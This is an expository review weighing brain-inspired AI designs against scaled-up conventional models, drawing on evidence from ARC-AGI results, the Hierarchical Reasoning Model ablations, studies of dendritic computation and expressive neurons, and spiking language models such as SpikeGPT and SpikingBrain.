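LeCun is nevertheless one of the best-known critics of copying the brain closely. In a 2019 paper for chip designers, he warned that biological inspiration "is fruitful but can be a trap". He also recounted that artificial neurons gave binary outputs from the 1950s to the 1980s, largely because computers could process them using only additions, and multiplication was computationally demanding. Backpropagation needs units with continuous outputs, which is one reason it didn't emerge until the late 1980s. Spiking networks return to binary outputs, so their designers need surrogate gradients to train them with backpropagation.

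LeCun made two criticisms of spiking networks themselves. He said that no learning algorithm for them came close to the accuracy of backpropagation with continuous values. This is out of date, since Yao and colleagues' network comes close on ImageNet. He also said that the algorithms didn't take advantage of anything peculiar to spikes. This criticism still applies to Yao and colleagues' network, because the order of its spikes makes no difference.

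If spikes aren't needed for computing, why do brains have them? *Why do neurons spike?*, an essay on a neuroscience blog, sets out a common theory that they solve a problem of distance. A voltage that simply spreads along a fibre fades as it goes:

$$V(x) = V_0\,e^{-x/\lambda}$$

$V_0$ is the starting voltage, $x$ is the distance travelled and $\lambda$ is the distance over which the voltage falls to 37%. If $\lambda$ is one millimetre, only 0.005% of the signal is left after a centimetre. A spike doesn't fade, because the membrane regenerates it along the way. The retina fits this theory well. Most of its neurons communicate over short distances with graded voltages, while the cells that send signals out of the eye produce spikes. A computer can send a precise number across a chip without loss, so on this view an artificial neuron doesn't need to spike.

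The distance theory may be right about why spikes evolved, but it doesn't settle what they do now. *Rate vs. timing (XVIII) Spiking as analog-digital conversion*, from the same blog, gives the example of standing upright, which may have allowed people to make tools but doesn't explain toolmaking. Spikes could likewise have acquired new uses, and the barn owl's use of microsecond differences suggests that they did. The theory removes one reason to assume that AI needs spikes, but experiments are still needed to show whether they help.

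Bill Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, argued in a debate reported in Physics World's *Are neuromorphic systems the future of high-performance computing?* that spikes are an inefficient way to represent numbers. A neuron that sends a number between 0 and 255 as a count of spikes may need 255 of them, while an ordinary chip needs eight binary digits. Ralph Etienne-Cummings of Johns Hopkins University, who argued the other side, said that the information lies in the intervals between spikes. A single spike in one of 256 time slots can carry the same number, but the receiver may have to wait for all 256 slots. The better code depends on whether energy or time matters more.

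### Taking the principles and leaving the parts

A researcher can reject spiking neurons without accepting Sutton's view. LeCun, for example, also doesn't think that scaling up language models is enough. In a New York Times interview that NYU (2026) summarised, he said the industry's focus on them risks stalling progress, and called for systems that better understand the physical world.

The fullest statement of the middle position is *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 review by Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and three colleagues. They use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. They look to the brain for problems and algorithms and mostly ignore the machinery, an approach they contrast with both Blue Brain and neuromorphic chips. Silicon and living tissue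 have different strengths, so the best way to run an algorithm on a chip may look nothing like a neuron.

One of their examples is replay. While a rat rests, cells in its hippocampus repeat patterns of activity from its earlier movements. DeepMind's 2015 system for playing Atari games similarly stored its experiences and trained on random samples of them. It averaged about 317 points in the game Breakout with replay and 10 without. It is not clear that the idea had to come from neuroscience, however, because the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had used the method in 1992 to get more out of limited experience.

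Anthony Zador and colleagues argued in *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023) that AI should learn from what all animals do well. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", which compares an artificial animal's behaviour with that of the real one. Animals evolved the ability to move about and cope with a changing world over hundreds of millions of years, whereas language and chess are recent human achievements. If intelligence is built on the abilities that people share with other animals, AI development should not start with systems that handle only text.

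This position is easier to defend than brain copying, partly because it claims less. But almost any successful method resembles something in the brain at some level of description, so supporters can claim successes for it after the fact. The position is more useful when it leads to a specific design that researchers can test with and without the borrowed principle. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, discussed below, is a good example.

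### Scores on tests of general ability

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests intended to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. The third version consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis by ARC Prize, which runs the test. This was in the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in an adapted setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That score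 also came from an adapted setup. Its standard score was 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The Remote Labor Index, which is closer to ordinary work, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

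The main scores for HTM, Monty, Spaun and BrainCog come from much narrower tests, such as spotting anomalies, recognising household objects and recalling lists of digits, so they don't show how these systems would do on the broader ones. Spaun, at least, would have little chance on ARC-AGI-3, because each game is a new task and Spaun can't learn completely new tasks.

These results are strong evidence for general learning methods, but neither test demonstrates AGI. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached it, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but poor at working out what its user wants. With a score of 41.3%, more than half of the freelance projects fell below professional standard.

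There is also a dispute about which theory the results support. While playing, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for the objects, rules and planned moves in each game. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, calls this result vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But Sutton's view also predicts this result if Astra learned to build such models instead of having them built in. As Marcus also notes, outsiders know little about how the system works, so they can't say how much its designers built in.

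### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a small company in Singapore, appeared to have found a brain-inspired alternative to large scale. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented a network with 27 million parameters that solved hard Sudokus and mazes. The network also scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a test that shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks for the grid that completes another pair by the same rule. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger language model, scored 34.5%.

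The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has two modules, which Wang and colleagues compare to fast and slow rhythms in the brain. For an input $x$, the low-level module updates its state $z_L$ several times while the high-level state $z_H$ stays fixed. The high-level module then updates once:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\ z_H,\ x) \quad \text{(repeated)}, \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\ z_L)$$

The slow, high-level module is supposed to plan while the fast, low-level one works out the details. In the experiments, the low-level module updated twice for each high-level update, and the model went through this cycle twice before producing an answer. An outer loop fed the final states back in to start another attempt, for up to 16 attempts in total. Each attempt involves six module updates, and each module has four layers, so 16 attempts amount to a network 384 layers deep ($6 \times 4 \times 16$).

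In training, the model receives the correct answer after every attempt. Errors pass back through only the last update of each module, which saves memory. Wang and colleagues also consider this more biologically plausible than backpropagation through time. The model otherwise has little in common with the brain, since both modules are ordinary transformers of identical design, with no spikes or columns.

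Wang and colleagues did look for a closer likeness after training. They measured how many independent directions each module's activity varied in, using the participation ratio:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activity along direction $i$. If the activity varies equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. After training on Sudoku, the ratio was about 90 for the high-level module and 30 for the low-level one. Before training, the two modules had ratios of about 41 and 42, so learning produced the difference. In a mouse's cortex, higher areas also have larger ratios than sensory areas. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and it doesn't show that the difference between the modules helps the model solve puzzles.

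The claim that HRM learned from only 1,000 examples also needs qualification. Its near-perfect Sudoku score came from training on 3.8 million puzzles. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that HRM solved 55% when trained on 1,000 puzzles. For ARC-AGI, the HRM team turned each of 960 tasks into as many as 1,000 versions by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids.

### What produced HRM's score

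ARC Prize tested HRM on hidden puzzles and then changed the model's parts one at a time. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, gives scores of 32% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, at a cost of $1.48 per task, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The table gives the main experiments, which used the public puzzles.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Replace both modules with one transformer of the same size | Within about 5 percentage points of HRM |
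| Allow one round of refinement instead of none in training | Gain of 13 points |
| Allow eight outer loops instead of one in training | Score doubled |
| Train only on the 400 tasks used in the test | Score fell from 41% to 31% |
| Use 300 altered versions of each task instead of 1,000 | Nearly the same score |

The first row is the most important for brain-inspired AI. ARC Prize replaced HRM's fast and slow modules with a transformer but kept the training method, and most of the performance remained. The small remaining difference may not come from the hierarchy either, because HRM used more computation than the transformer. Most of the gain came from the outer loop, in which the model repeatedly revises its answer. The loop mattered more in training than at test time, since a model trained with many rounds was over 15 points better even when it was tested with only one.

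The experiments also show that HRM isn't a general puzzle solver. It is trained on the example pairs from the test tasks, though not on the test answers. Each version of a task has its own label, and the model uses this label and the input grid to determine which rule to apply. It therefore can't attempt a new puzzle until it has been trained on that puzzle's examples. Its skill at Sudoku is similarly narrow. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that HRM, trained on 9 × 9 grids, solved 64% of 9 × 9 puzzles but no 4 × 4 ones, and couldn't process larger grids.

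Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, then removed the biologically inspired features altogether. The Tiny Recursive Model has one two-layer network, which alternately revises its intermediate reasoning and its answer. With 7 million parameters, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. On Sudoku it scored 87.4% with one network and 82.4% with separate networks for the two tasks. Restoring HRM's shortcut for passing back errors, the feature Wang and colleagues had defended most directly as brain-like, cut the Sudoku score to 56.5%.

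Later work also cast doubt on the division between planner and worker. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) disabled or swapped HRM's two states while it ran. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* reports that the high-level state held most of the developing solution in Sudoku, while the low-level state held the partly built path in mazes. A transformer with a single repeatedly updated state also did slightly better than HRM on complete Sudokus.

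HRM and its successor show that a very small network can do well on puzzles that much larger ones failed at the time, which challenges the idea that only size matters. But they succeeded by repeatedly revising their answers and training on the puzzles being tested, and both methods use more computation per problem. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found that solving many altered copies of each puzzle and taking a vote also contributed to the smaller model's score. These results are consistent with Sutton's argument, which is about general ways to use computation, not the number of parameters. Large models have since scored far higher on ARC-AGI-2, where Mowshowitz quotes a figure of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

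### Data, continual learning and money

Supporters of brain-like AI reply that test scores don't show how much data the large models need. LeCun made a similar point about the AI of 2019, saying that a person learns to drive in about 30 hours, while reinforcement learning would probably have needed millions. He proposed that machines learn by predicting what they will observe, which doesn't require a different kind of neuron. The best evidence for brain-like AI is Monty's ability to learn an object from a few views, although much of that ability comes from built-in geometry.

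ARC-AGI-3 complicates the reply because it measures how much experience a player needs in an unfamiliar game. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The comparison leaves out everything Astra learned before the game, but also a person's childhood and the evolution of the human brain. Evolution's contribution is hard to estimate. Zador pointed out in 2019 that the human genome is far too small to specify the brain's wiring in full. It has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. The genome must therefore encode compact rules for building a brain that learns quickly, and finding those rules is a sensible goal for NeuroAI.

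A second reply is that people keep learning throughout their lives, while developers usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it. In the two ARC-AGI-3 setups, GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting scored 98.6% when it kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, but 62.7% when it had only its notes. Much of what it learned about a game was apparently in temporary memory. HTM, e-prop and Monty can all update what they have stored during use, which is an advantage of their designs. They have shown this only on small problems, such as predicting taxi demand or recognizing 77 household objects, and nobody knows whether the advantage would hold in a system with much broader knowledge.

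The third reply is that brain-inspired AI has never had comparable investment. LeCun's own history partly supports this, since he argues that the available hardware and software limit which ideas researchers pursue. Graphics chips multiply large blocks of numbers well but handle occasional spikes poorly. He also expects that future networks, with most of their units inactive at any moment, may benefit from hardware that responds only to activity.

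After a talk, LeCun criticised HTM and IBM's spiking chip TrueNorth for failing to beat any standard benchmark. *Machine Learning As a Fashion Industry* (2015) replies that LeCun spent two decades working on convolutional networks while they couldn't beat one either. But those networks proved useful long before the two decades were over. LeCun reports that by the late 1990s his team's system was reading between 10% and 20% of all bank cheques in the United States.

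Some brain-inspired research has been well funded. The Human Brain Project and Vicarious each had hundreds of millions to spend, though large AI companies now spend far more. Unequal funding could explain why no one has built a spiking system as large as Astra, but not why HRM's hierarchy added so little. ARC Prize compared HRM with a transformer that had the same number of parameters, used the same training data and needed less computation.

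## Whether biological detail adds computing power

HRM borrowed an idea about fast and slow brain rhythms but no neurons, so ARC Prize's experiments leave open whether real neurons do something that AI lacks. The argument for copying them has three steps:

1. Real neurons compute more than the units of an ANN.
2. Intelligence depends on that extra computation.
3. Networks of simple units can't supply it at a reasonable cost.

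All three have to be true. If simple units can do the same job efficiently, engineers have no reason to build complicated ones, however sophisticated real neurons are.

### One spiking neuron against many ordinary units

Maass (1997) proved in *Networks of Spiking Neurons* that one spiking neuron can solve some problems that take an ANN many units. In his model, each input spike produces a brief pulse of voltage after a delay that can differ between connections.

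One of the problems is to decide whether any two of $n$ numbers are equal. Each number sets when one input fires, so equal numbers produce spikes that arrive together. If the threshold is 1.5 times the height of a single pulse, the neuron fires when two pulses coincide and stays silent when they are well separated. Either answer is acceptable when the closest two numbers are unequal but differ by less than 1, so the timing doesn't have to be perfect.

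| Problem | Spiking neurons | ANN units with all-or-nothing output | ANN units with graded output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two lists of $n$ bits both have a 1 in the same place? | 1 | At least $n/\log_2(n+1)$ | At least proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ or $n^{1/4}$, depending on the unit's function |
| Are any two of $n$ numbers equal? | 1 | At least proportional to $n\log n$, in the first layer | At least $(n-4)/2 - 1$ |

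Two input spikes are rarely enough to make a cortical neuron fire, so Maass also analysed a version in which six must coincide. For a neuron with 10,000 synapses, a common estimate, the equivalent ANN needs at least 1,663 hidden units.

Maass also describes a case in which a small biological detail determines whether a network can solve a problem at all. If each input spike raises the voltage by a fixed amount for a fixed time, no network of such neurons, however large, can decide whether $x_1 + x_2 = x_3$ for any three numbers between 0 and 1, although three all-or-nothing ANN units can. If the voltage instead rises gradually, as it does in real neurons, a stronger input makes it reach the threshold sooner. The neuron's firing time can then represent a weighted sum, which removes the limitation.

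The proofs establish a real advantage, but only in the number of units and only on problems that suit a coincidence detector. The single neuron still needs 10,000 synapses. An ordinary program can sort 10,000 numbers and check neighbouring ones for equality in roughly 140,000 comparisons, a trivial amount of work for a computer. The proofs also depend on spike timing, which many trained SNNs, including Yao and colleagues' network, don't use.

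### What a human dendrite can do

Maass's neuron adds up its inputs, but real dendrites can combine them in more complicated ways. In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported recordings from neurons in layers 2 and 3 of human cortex, in tissue surgically removed from patients. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, they found a new kind of calcium spike in the dendrites. It is largest when the input barely reaches the threshold and shrinks as the input grows.

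This response would let a dendrite compute "exclusive or" (XOR), responding to either of two inputs but not to both. A standard ANN unit can't do this. Suppose it responds when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. It gives no response without input only if $\theta \ge 0$, and it responds to each input alone only if $w_1 > \theta$ and $w_2 > \theta$. But then $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta \ge \theta$, so it also responds to both together.

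The evidence for XOR is less direct than the evidence for the calcium spike. As *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* notes, Gidon and colleagues demonstrated XOR in a computer model based on their recordings. XOR is also easy to reproduce with ordinary ANN units. One unit can compute $\max(0,\ x_1 - x_2)$, another can compute $\max(0,\ x_2 - x_1)$, and their sum is XOR. The discovery shows that a human neuron can probably do more than an ANN unit, but in this case two extra units are enough to match it.

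### Imitating one cortical neuron

The best-known attempt to measure the whole difference is *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020; final version 2021), which tests how large an ANN has to be to imitate one neuron.

They started with an existing model of a layer 5 neuron from rat cortex, which has a realistic dendritic tree with 12 ion channels in each section. They sent random spikes to synapses all over the tree and recorded when the model fired. They then trained ANNs to predict from the same input whether it would fire in each millisecond. Their main score was the probability that a network rates a moment with a spike higher than one without, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

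| Simulated neuron | Network that imitated it well | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neuron | 1 hidden unit | 0.997 |
| Layer 5 neuron without NMDA current | 1 layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
| Complete layer 5 neuron | 7 layers of 128 channels | 0.991 |

The difference comes from the NMDA receptor, an ion channel at excitatory synapses. It passes more current when the voltage of the surrounding membrane is already raised, so neighbouring synapses that are active together strengthen each other's effect. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the receptor but kept the neuron's branches and other ion channels, a single-layer network could now imitate the neuron. Most of the measured complexity therefore came from interactions between synapses.

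*In the Spotlight*, a page from ELSC, the brain-research centre where Beniaguev and colleagues work, equates one cortical neuron with about 600 to 900 ordinary units. Beniaguev and colleagues describe their network's size as an upper bound because a smaller network might do the same job, and later work has found much smaller ones. The original seven-layer network has 9.2 million parameters, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, which adds that a four-layer version was almost as accurate.

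Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2024), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, reduced the number much further. The seven-layer network has no memory of its own, so it has to work out the neuron's state from a long stretch of past input. Their Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron instead keeps a set of memory values $m$ and updates them at each step:

$$m_t = \kappa\, m_{t-1} + \lambda\,(1-\kappa)\,\tanh\big(g(s_t,\ \kappa\, m_{t-1})\big)$$

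Here $\kappa$ sets how quickly each memory fades, $s_t$ is the current synaptic input, $\lambda$ scales the update and $g$ is a small ANN. The basic version matched the simulated neuron to the same standard of accuracy with 53,000 parameters, and a version that first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses did so with 8,000. A standard LSTM needed 266,000.

The simulated neuron has 1,278 inputs, so a model of it with 8,000 parameters has about six per input, compared with one for an ordinary ANN unit. By this measure a cortical neuron is more complicated than an ANN unit, but not thousands of times more. The model also imitates a simulation receiving random spikes, so it doesn't show how much of this complexity an animal uses.

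Much of a single neuron's behaviour may also average out in a large group. EPFL's *Brain models draw closer to real-life neurons* describes work by Valentin Schmutz, Johanni Brea and Wulfram Gerstner showing that the combined activity of large, varied populations of spiking neurons can follow the smooth dynamics of a conventional recurrent network. The number of simple units needed to replace brain tissue therefore depends on whether they must reproduce every spike or only the population's activity.

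### Do brains use these interactions?

Recordings from animals might seem to answer this. A recent analysis of activity in the hippocampus, the visual cortex and the worm *C. elegans* found that a model without interactions between inputs predicted much of it. The model gives the probability that a neuron fires as

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_i w_i x_i\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if input $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. This is an ordinary ANN unit. Safaai and Sabatini (2026), in *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity*, argue that its success doesn't show how the neurons work.

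For example, if two inputs almost never fire together, a neuron that computes XOR looks like one that fires whenever either input does, so an ordinary unit can predict it well. In one of Safaai and Sabatini's simulations, the neuron's response depended entirely on interactions between inputs, yet the model without interactions captured about 84% of the available information when the inputs were strongly correlated.

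They also took small groups of hippocampal cells that seemed to fit the simple model well and recalculated the results as if every combination of inputs were equally common. In about half the groups, the apparent fit depended on which combinations had been common in the recording. Because they had selected the groups for their good fit, this doesn't mean that half of all neurons depend on interactions.

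This is a good reason not to treat the recordings as proof that neurons are simple. But a response to a combination that hardly ever occurs can't contribute much to everyday behaviour. It might matter in unfamiliar situations, which would be relevant to general intelligence, but testing that requires data from those situations.

### A small network of complicated neurons

In August 2024 Linxuan He and colleagues in China proposed using more complex neurons as an alternative to building ever larger models. They called the usual approach "external complexity", because it adds more units, and their own "internal complexity", because it makes each unit more complex. Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Scientists Establish Brain-Inspired Network Model to Bridge AI, Neuroscience* (2024) presents the work as a response to conventional models' heavy use of computing resources. Live Science's *Novel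 Chinese computing architecture 'inspired by human brain' can lead to AGI* reports that the researchers hope their approach will one day lead to AGI.

He and colleagues built a network of Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and showed mathematically that a larger network of LIF neurons could behave equivalently. They replaced each Hodgkin-Huxley neuron with four LIF neurons whose parameters change over time. The two kinds of network performed similarly at recognising overlapping pictures of clothing and at control tasks learned from rewards. These tasks are small and cover far less than general intelligence would require.

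Complicated neurons also have less of an advantage than the number of units suggests, because using a quarter as many neurons doesn't by itself reduce the computation a network needs. By Izhikevich's operation counts, which *Implementation of a 12-Million Hodgkin-Huxley Neuron Network on a Single Chip* (2020) also uses, four LIF neurons need a sixtieth as much computation as one Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. If both models used time steps of the same length, the four LIF neurons would still need only a sixth as much. Changing the LIF neurons' parameters over time adds some computation, and a network with fewer neurons may need less for its connections, so the total depends on the wiring.

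The equivalence also weakens the case for copying neurons. If four simple neurons can replace one complicated neuron, simple units can supply the extra computation, and the choice between them is a matter of efficiency. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations make the spike more realistic but don't add dendrites, which is where Beniaguev and colleagues found most of the complexity. In BrainCog's Flappy Bird experiment, a simplified Hodgkin-Huxley neuron also brought little benefit.

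### Varied neurons and borrowed wiring

Real neurons differ in how long they retain their input, and *A Diversity of Intrinsic Timescales Underlie Neural Computations* discusses possible causes, such as differences in their receptors. In 2021, Nicolas Perez-Nieves and colleagues ran a fairer test by training the same small SNN twice, first with the same time constants for every neuron and then with separate, learned ones. The varied time constants raised accuracy from about 72% to 83% on Cramer's spoken digits but made almost no difference on N-MNIST, where timing matters little.

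Separate time constants add well under 1% to the number of parameters and very little computation, so a larger network can't explain the improvement. This is good evidence that the biological feature helps with tasks that unfold over time. But an LSTM's gates can do the same job, as they can for the adapting neurons in Bellec and colleagues' networks, and the LSTM in Cramer's comparison still scored higher.

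In 2022 Guozhang Chen, Franz Scherr and Wolfgang Maass used surrogate gradients to train a detailed model of the mouse's primary visual cortex, with about 52,000 spiking neurons and wiring based on the brain's. The model learned five visual tasks, including recognising digits, detecting changes between images and adding up evidence over time. It also handled kinds of noise absent from its training better than a conventional convolutional network did.

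The two networks differed in size, wiring, units and input processing, so the comparison can't show which feature was responsible for the robustness. Simulating 52,000 neurons millisecond by millisecond to recognise digits also takes much more computation than running a small conventional network such as LeNet-5.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach to the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects motion. Their network has about 45,000 neurons of 64 types, connected according to the fly's connectome. Cells of the same type share properties, which leaves only 734 parameters to train. Once trained to estimate motion in videos, the network predicted the responses of many cell types in real flies, in agreement with 26 earlier studies.

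This is excellent evidence that knowing a circuit's wiring and task together can reveal how the circuit works. It doesn't show that detailed neurons are necessary, because the model's units are simple and don't spike. The main test measured how well the network predicted activity in the fly, not whether it estimated motion better than a conventional network given the same computation.

### Dendrites in artificial networks

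Dendrites are easier to test in conventional AI, because engineers can add a simple version of them to an ANN. A dendritic unit first combines small groups of inputs on separate branches and then combines the branches:

$$y = f\Big(\sum_j u_j\, f\Big(\sum_{i \in D_j} w_{ij}\,x_i\Big)\Big)$$

$D_j$ is the set of inputs to branch $j$, $w_{ij}$ are their weights and $u_j$ is the weight of the branch. For an image with 784 pixels, a fully connected unit needs 784 weights, but a unit with ten branches of 16 inputs each needs only 170.

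Chavlis and Poirazi (2024), in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, report that dendritic networks beat traditional ANNs on several image-classification tasks with far fewer parameters. They were also less prone to overfitting (learning accidental details of the training examples). Because the dendritic networks had fewer parameters to work with, their better performance is a gain in efficiency.

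However, each branch in the equation is an ordinary ANN unit. The dendritic network is therefore a conventional network with an extra layer and most of its connections removed, and its advantage comes from how the units are arranged. Convolutional networks also restrict which inputs each unit receives, so they would be a more informative comparison than fully connected ones. Removing connections saves computation only if the hardware can skip them.

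*Avoiding Catastrophe*, a paper from Numenta, used dendrites to help a network learn several tasks. The dendrites receive a signal that identifies the current task and adjusts how strongly each unit responds, so different tasks use different units. On a set of reinforcement-learning tasks, the network did far better than an ordinary one with 500,000 more parameters.

The paper concludes that a larger ordinary network can't replace the dendrites in this setting. But the experiment shows only that the ordinary network failed to learn the tasks with the training method used, because updates for one task interfered with another. A network of that size might still be able to represent a solution. The dendritic network also kept only a small share of its units active, which may explain part of its advantage.

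Dendrites may also have evolved partly for reasons that don't apply to AI. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* points out that dendrites' large surface area lets a neuron form many synapses in the brain's limited space. A unit in a computer program doesn't need surface area to receive more inputs.

### Splitting a fixed budget

The experiment closest to a direct test came in May 2026. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, asked whether a network with a fixed number of parameters should have many simple neurons or fewer complicated ones. They built networks of ELM neurons, whose complexity they could adjust by changing the number of memory values. The total budget is

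$$P = N\,(k_e + k_c)$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons, $k_e$ is the number of parameters inside each one and $k_c$ is the number for its connections. They used two tasks, adding two spoken digits and predicting the next character in text from Wikipedia.

On both tasks, networks of moderately complicated neurons did best. Very simple neurons performed poorly even in large numbers, and very complicated ones used so much of the budget that the network had too few of them. In the text task, quadrupling the budget moved the best design from 512 neurons with 15 memory values each to 1,024 neurons with 25, so the larger budget went to both more neurons and more complicated ones.

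Spieler and colleagues explain the result in terms of noise and redundancy. A neuron with too few parameters only roughly approximates the signal it should represent. Adding parameters makes it more accurate, but with diminishing returns. Adding neurons provides more signals, but these increasingly repeat what other neurons already supply. The best design therefore balances the number of neurons against the number of parameters in each. Such a balance also worked best when the researchers fixed the number of operations or the running time instead of the total number of parameters.

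This is the strongest evidence so far that very simple units aren't always the best choice. The match between the 15 to 25 memory values and the roughly 20 that an ELM neuron needs to imitate a cortical cell may be a coincidence, because the best number rises with the budget. Spieler and colleagues found a similar trade-off in transformers, between the number of attention heads (parts that work in parallel) and the size of each, so the principle doesn't require copying neurons.

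A second experiment, from September 2026, tested whether brain-like wiring still helps when the neurons are complicated. In *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026) gave each ELM neuron either inputs that belong together, such as neighbouring sound frequencies, or the same number of random inputs. They kept the total number of parameters equal and repeated each test ten times.

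The organised inputs gave better accuracy on spoken digits and hand gestures at every network size. The advantage disappeared when the researchers first scrambled the order of the frequencies or directions of motion, so limiting the number of connections wasn't enough to produce it. The advantage also shrank as the neurons gained more memory values. It vanished on spoken digits, while a small gap remained on gestures. Adorante and colleagues conclude that complicated neurons can make up for less suitable wiring. These two features of the brain can therefore partly replace each other, so their benefits don't simply add up.

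### What would settle the question

Both 2026 experiments compare ELM networks only with other ELM networks, so they don't show whether the best ELM network would beat the best conventional design. A decisive test would train three kinds of network on the same broad set of tasks: one with the biological feature, one with the best available simple units, and one with simple units plus an ordinary addition of the same size as the feature, such as an extra gate. Comparing the first and third would show whether the feature's biological form matters or only the extra capacity.

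All three would need equal data, parameters, training computation and effort spent on tuning, as well as equal computation when in use. The researchers would also have to repeat the comparison at many sizes, because a feature that helps a small network may stop helping a large one. Suppose that error falls with computation $C$ according to

$$E = aC^{-b}$$

If the biological feature lowers $a$ but leaves $b$ unchanged, it saves the same proportion of computation at every size. With $b = 0.1$, for example, lowering the error by 10% is equivalent to using almost three times as much computation, since $(1/0.9)^{10} \approx 2.9$. The feature would be useful, but a larger conventional network could still match it. If the feature increases $b$, the saving grows with size, and a network of simple units needs a growing multiple of the computation to match it. Only an increase in $b$ would strongly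 support the claim that AGI needs the brain's kind of neuron.

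## Whether spiking networks work at the scale of language models

Language is a good test for spiking networks because researchers know much about how conventional language models improve with more computation. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Its perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

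The most capable spiking language models so far were converted from conventional models that had already learned language. Conversion mainly tests whether spikes can carry existing knowledge. Some researchers instead train a spiking language model from random starting weights, which tests whether a spiking network can learn language.

### From SpikeGPT to conversion

Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues released SpikeGPT, an early spiking model that generates text, in 2023. One version had 216 million parameters. They based SpikeGPT on RWKV, a non-spiking design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the text. *SymbolicLight V1* (Liu, 2026) describes SpikeGPT as mixing continuous values in its internal state with spikes for its activations.

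The released model did little better than guessing on two standard tests. *NeuronSpark* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.8% on PIQA, which has two-choice questions about everyday physical reasoning, so guessing would score 50%. On HellaSwag, which offers four possible endings to a passage, the model scored 25.8%, and guessing would score 25%.

Conversion produced better scores for less training. *SpikingMamba* (2025) used distillation, training a spiking model to imitate the outputs of Mamba, a conventional model that also reads text one token at a time. After 7 billion tokens of training, the spiking version had a lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than SpikeGPT and another spiking model trained from scratch. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) applied distillation to models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. After 10 billion tokens, its largest model could hold a simple dialogue.

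The SpikingBrain project, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, took conversion furthest. In September 2025 it released two models, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, both made from Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, April 2026) presented a 5-billion-parameter model made from the newer Qwen3-4B.

### Rebuilding Qwen

Most of the work in SpikingBrain went into attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones. In standard attention, the model compares every token with every token before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention avoids this by keeping a running memory:

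$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t, \qquad o_t = q_t S_t$$

Here the model computes two vectors, $k_t$ and $v_t$, from the current token and adds their product to a table of numbers, $S$. It then uses a third vector, $q_t$, to read the output $o_t$ from the table. Because the table never grows, each new token takes the same amount of work however long the text is, but the table can't preserve every detail of a long text.

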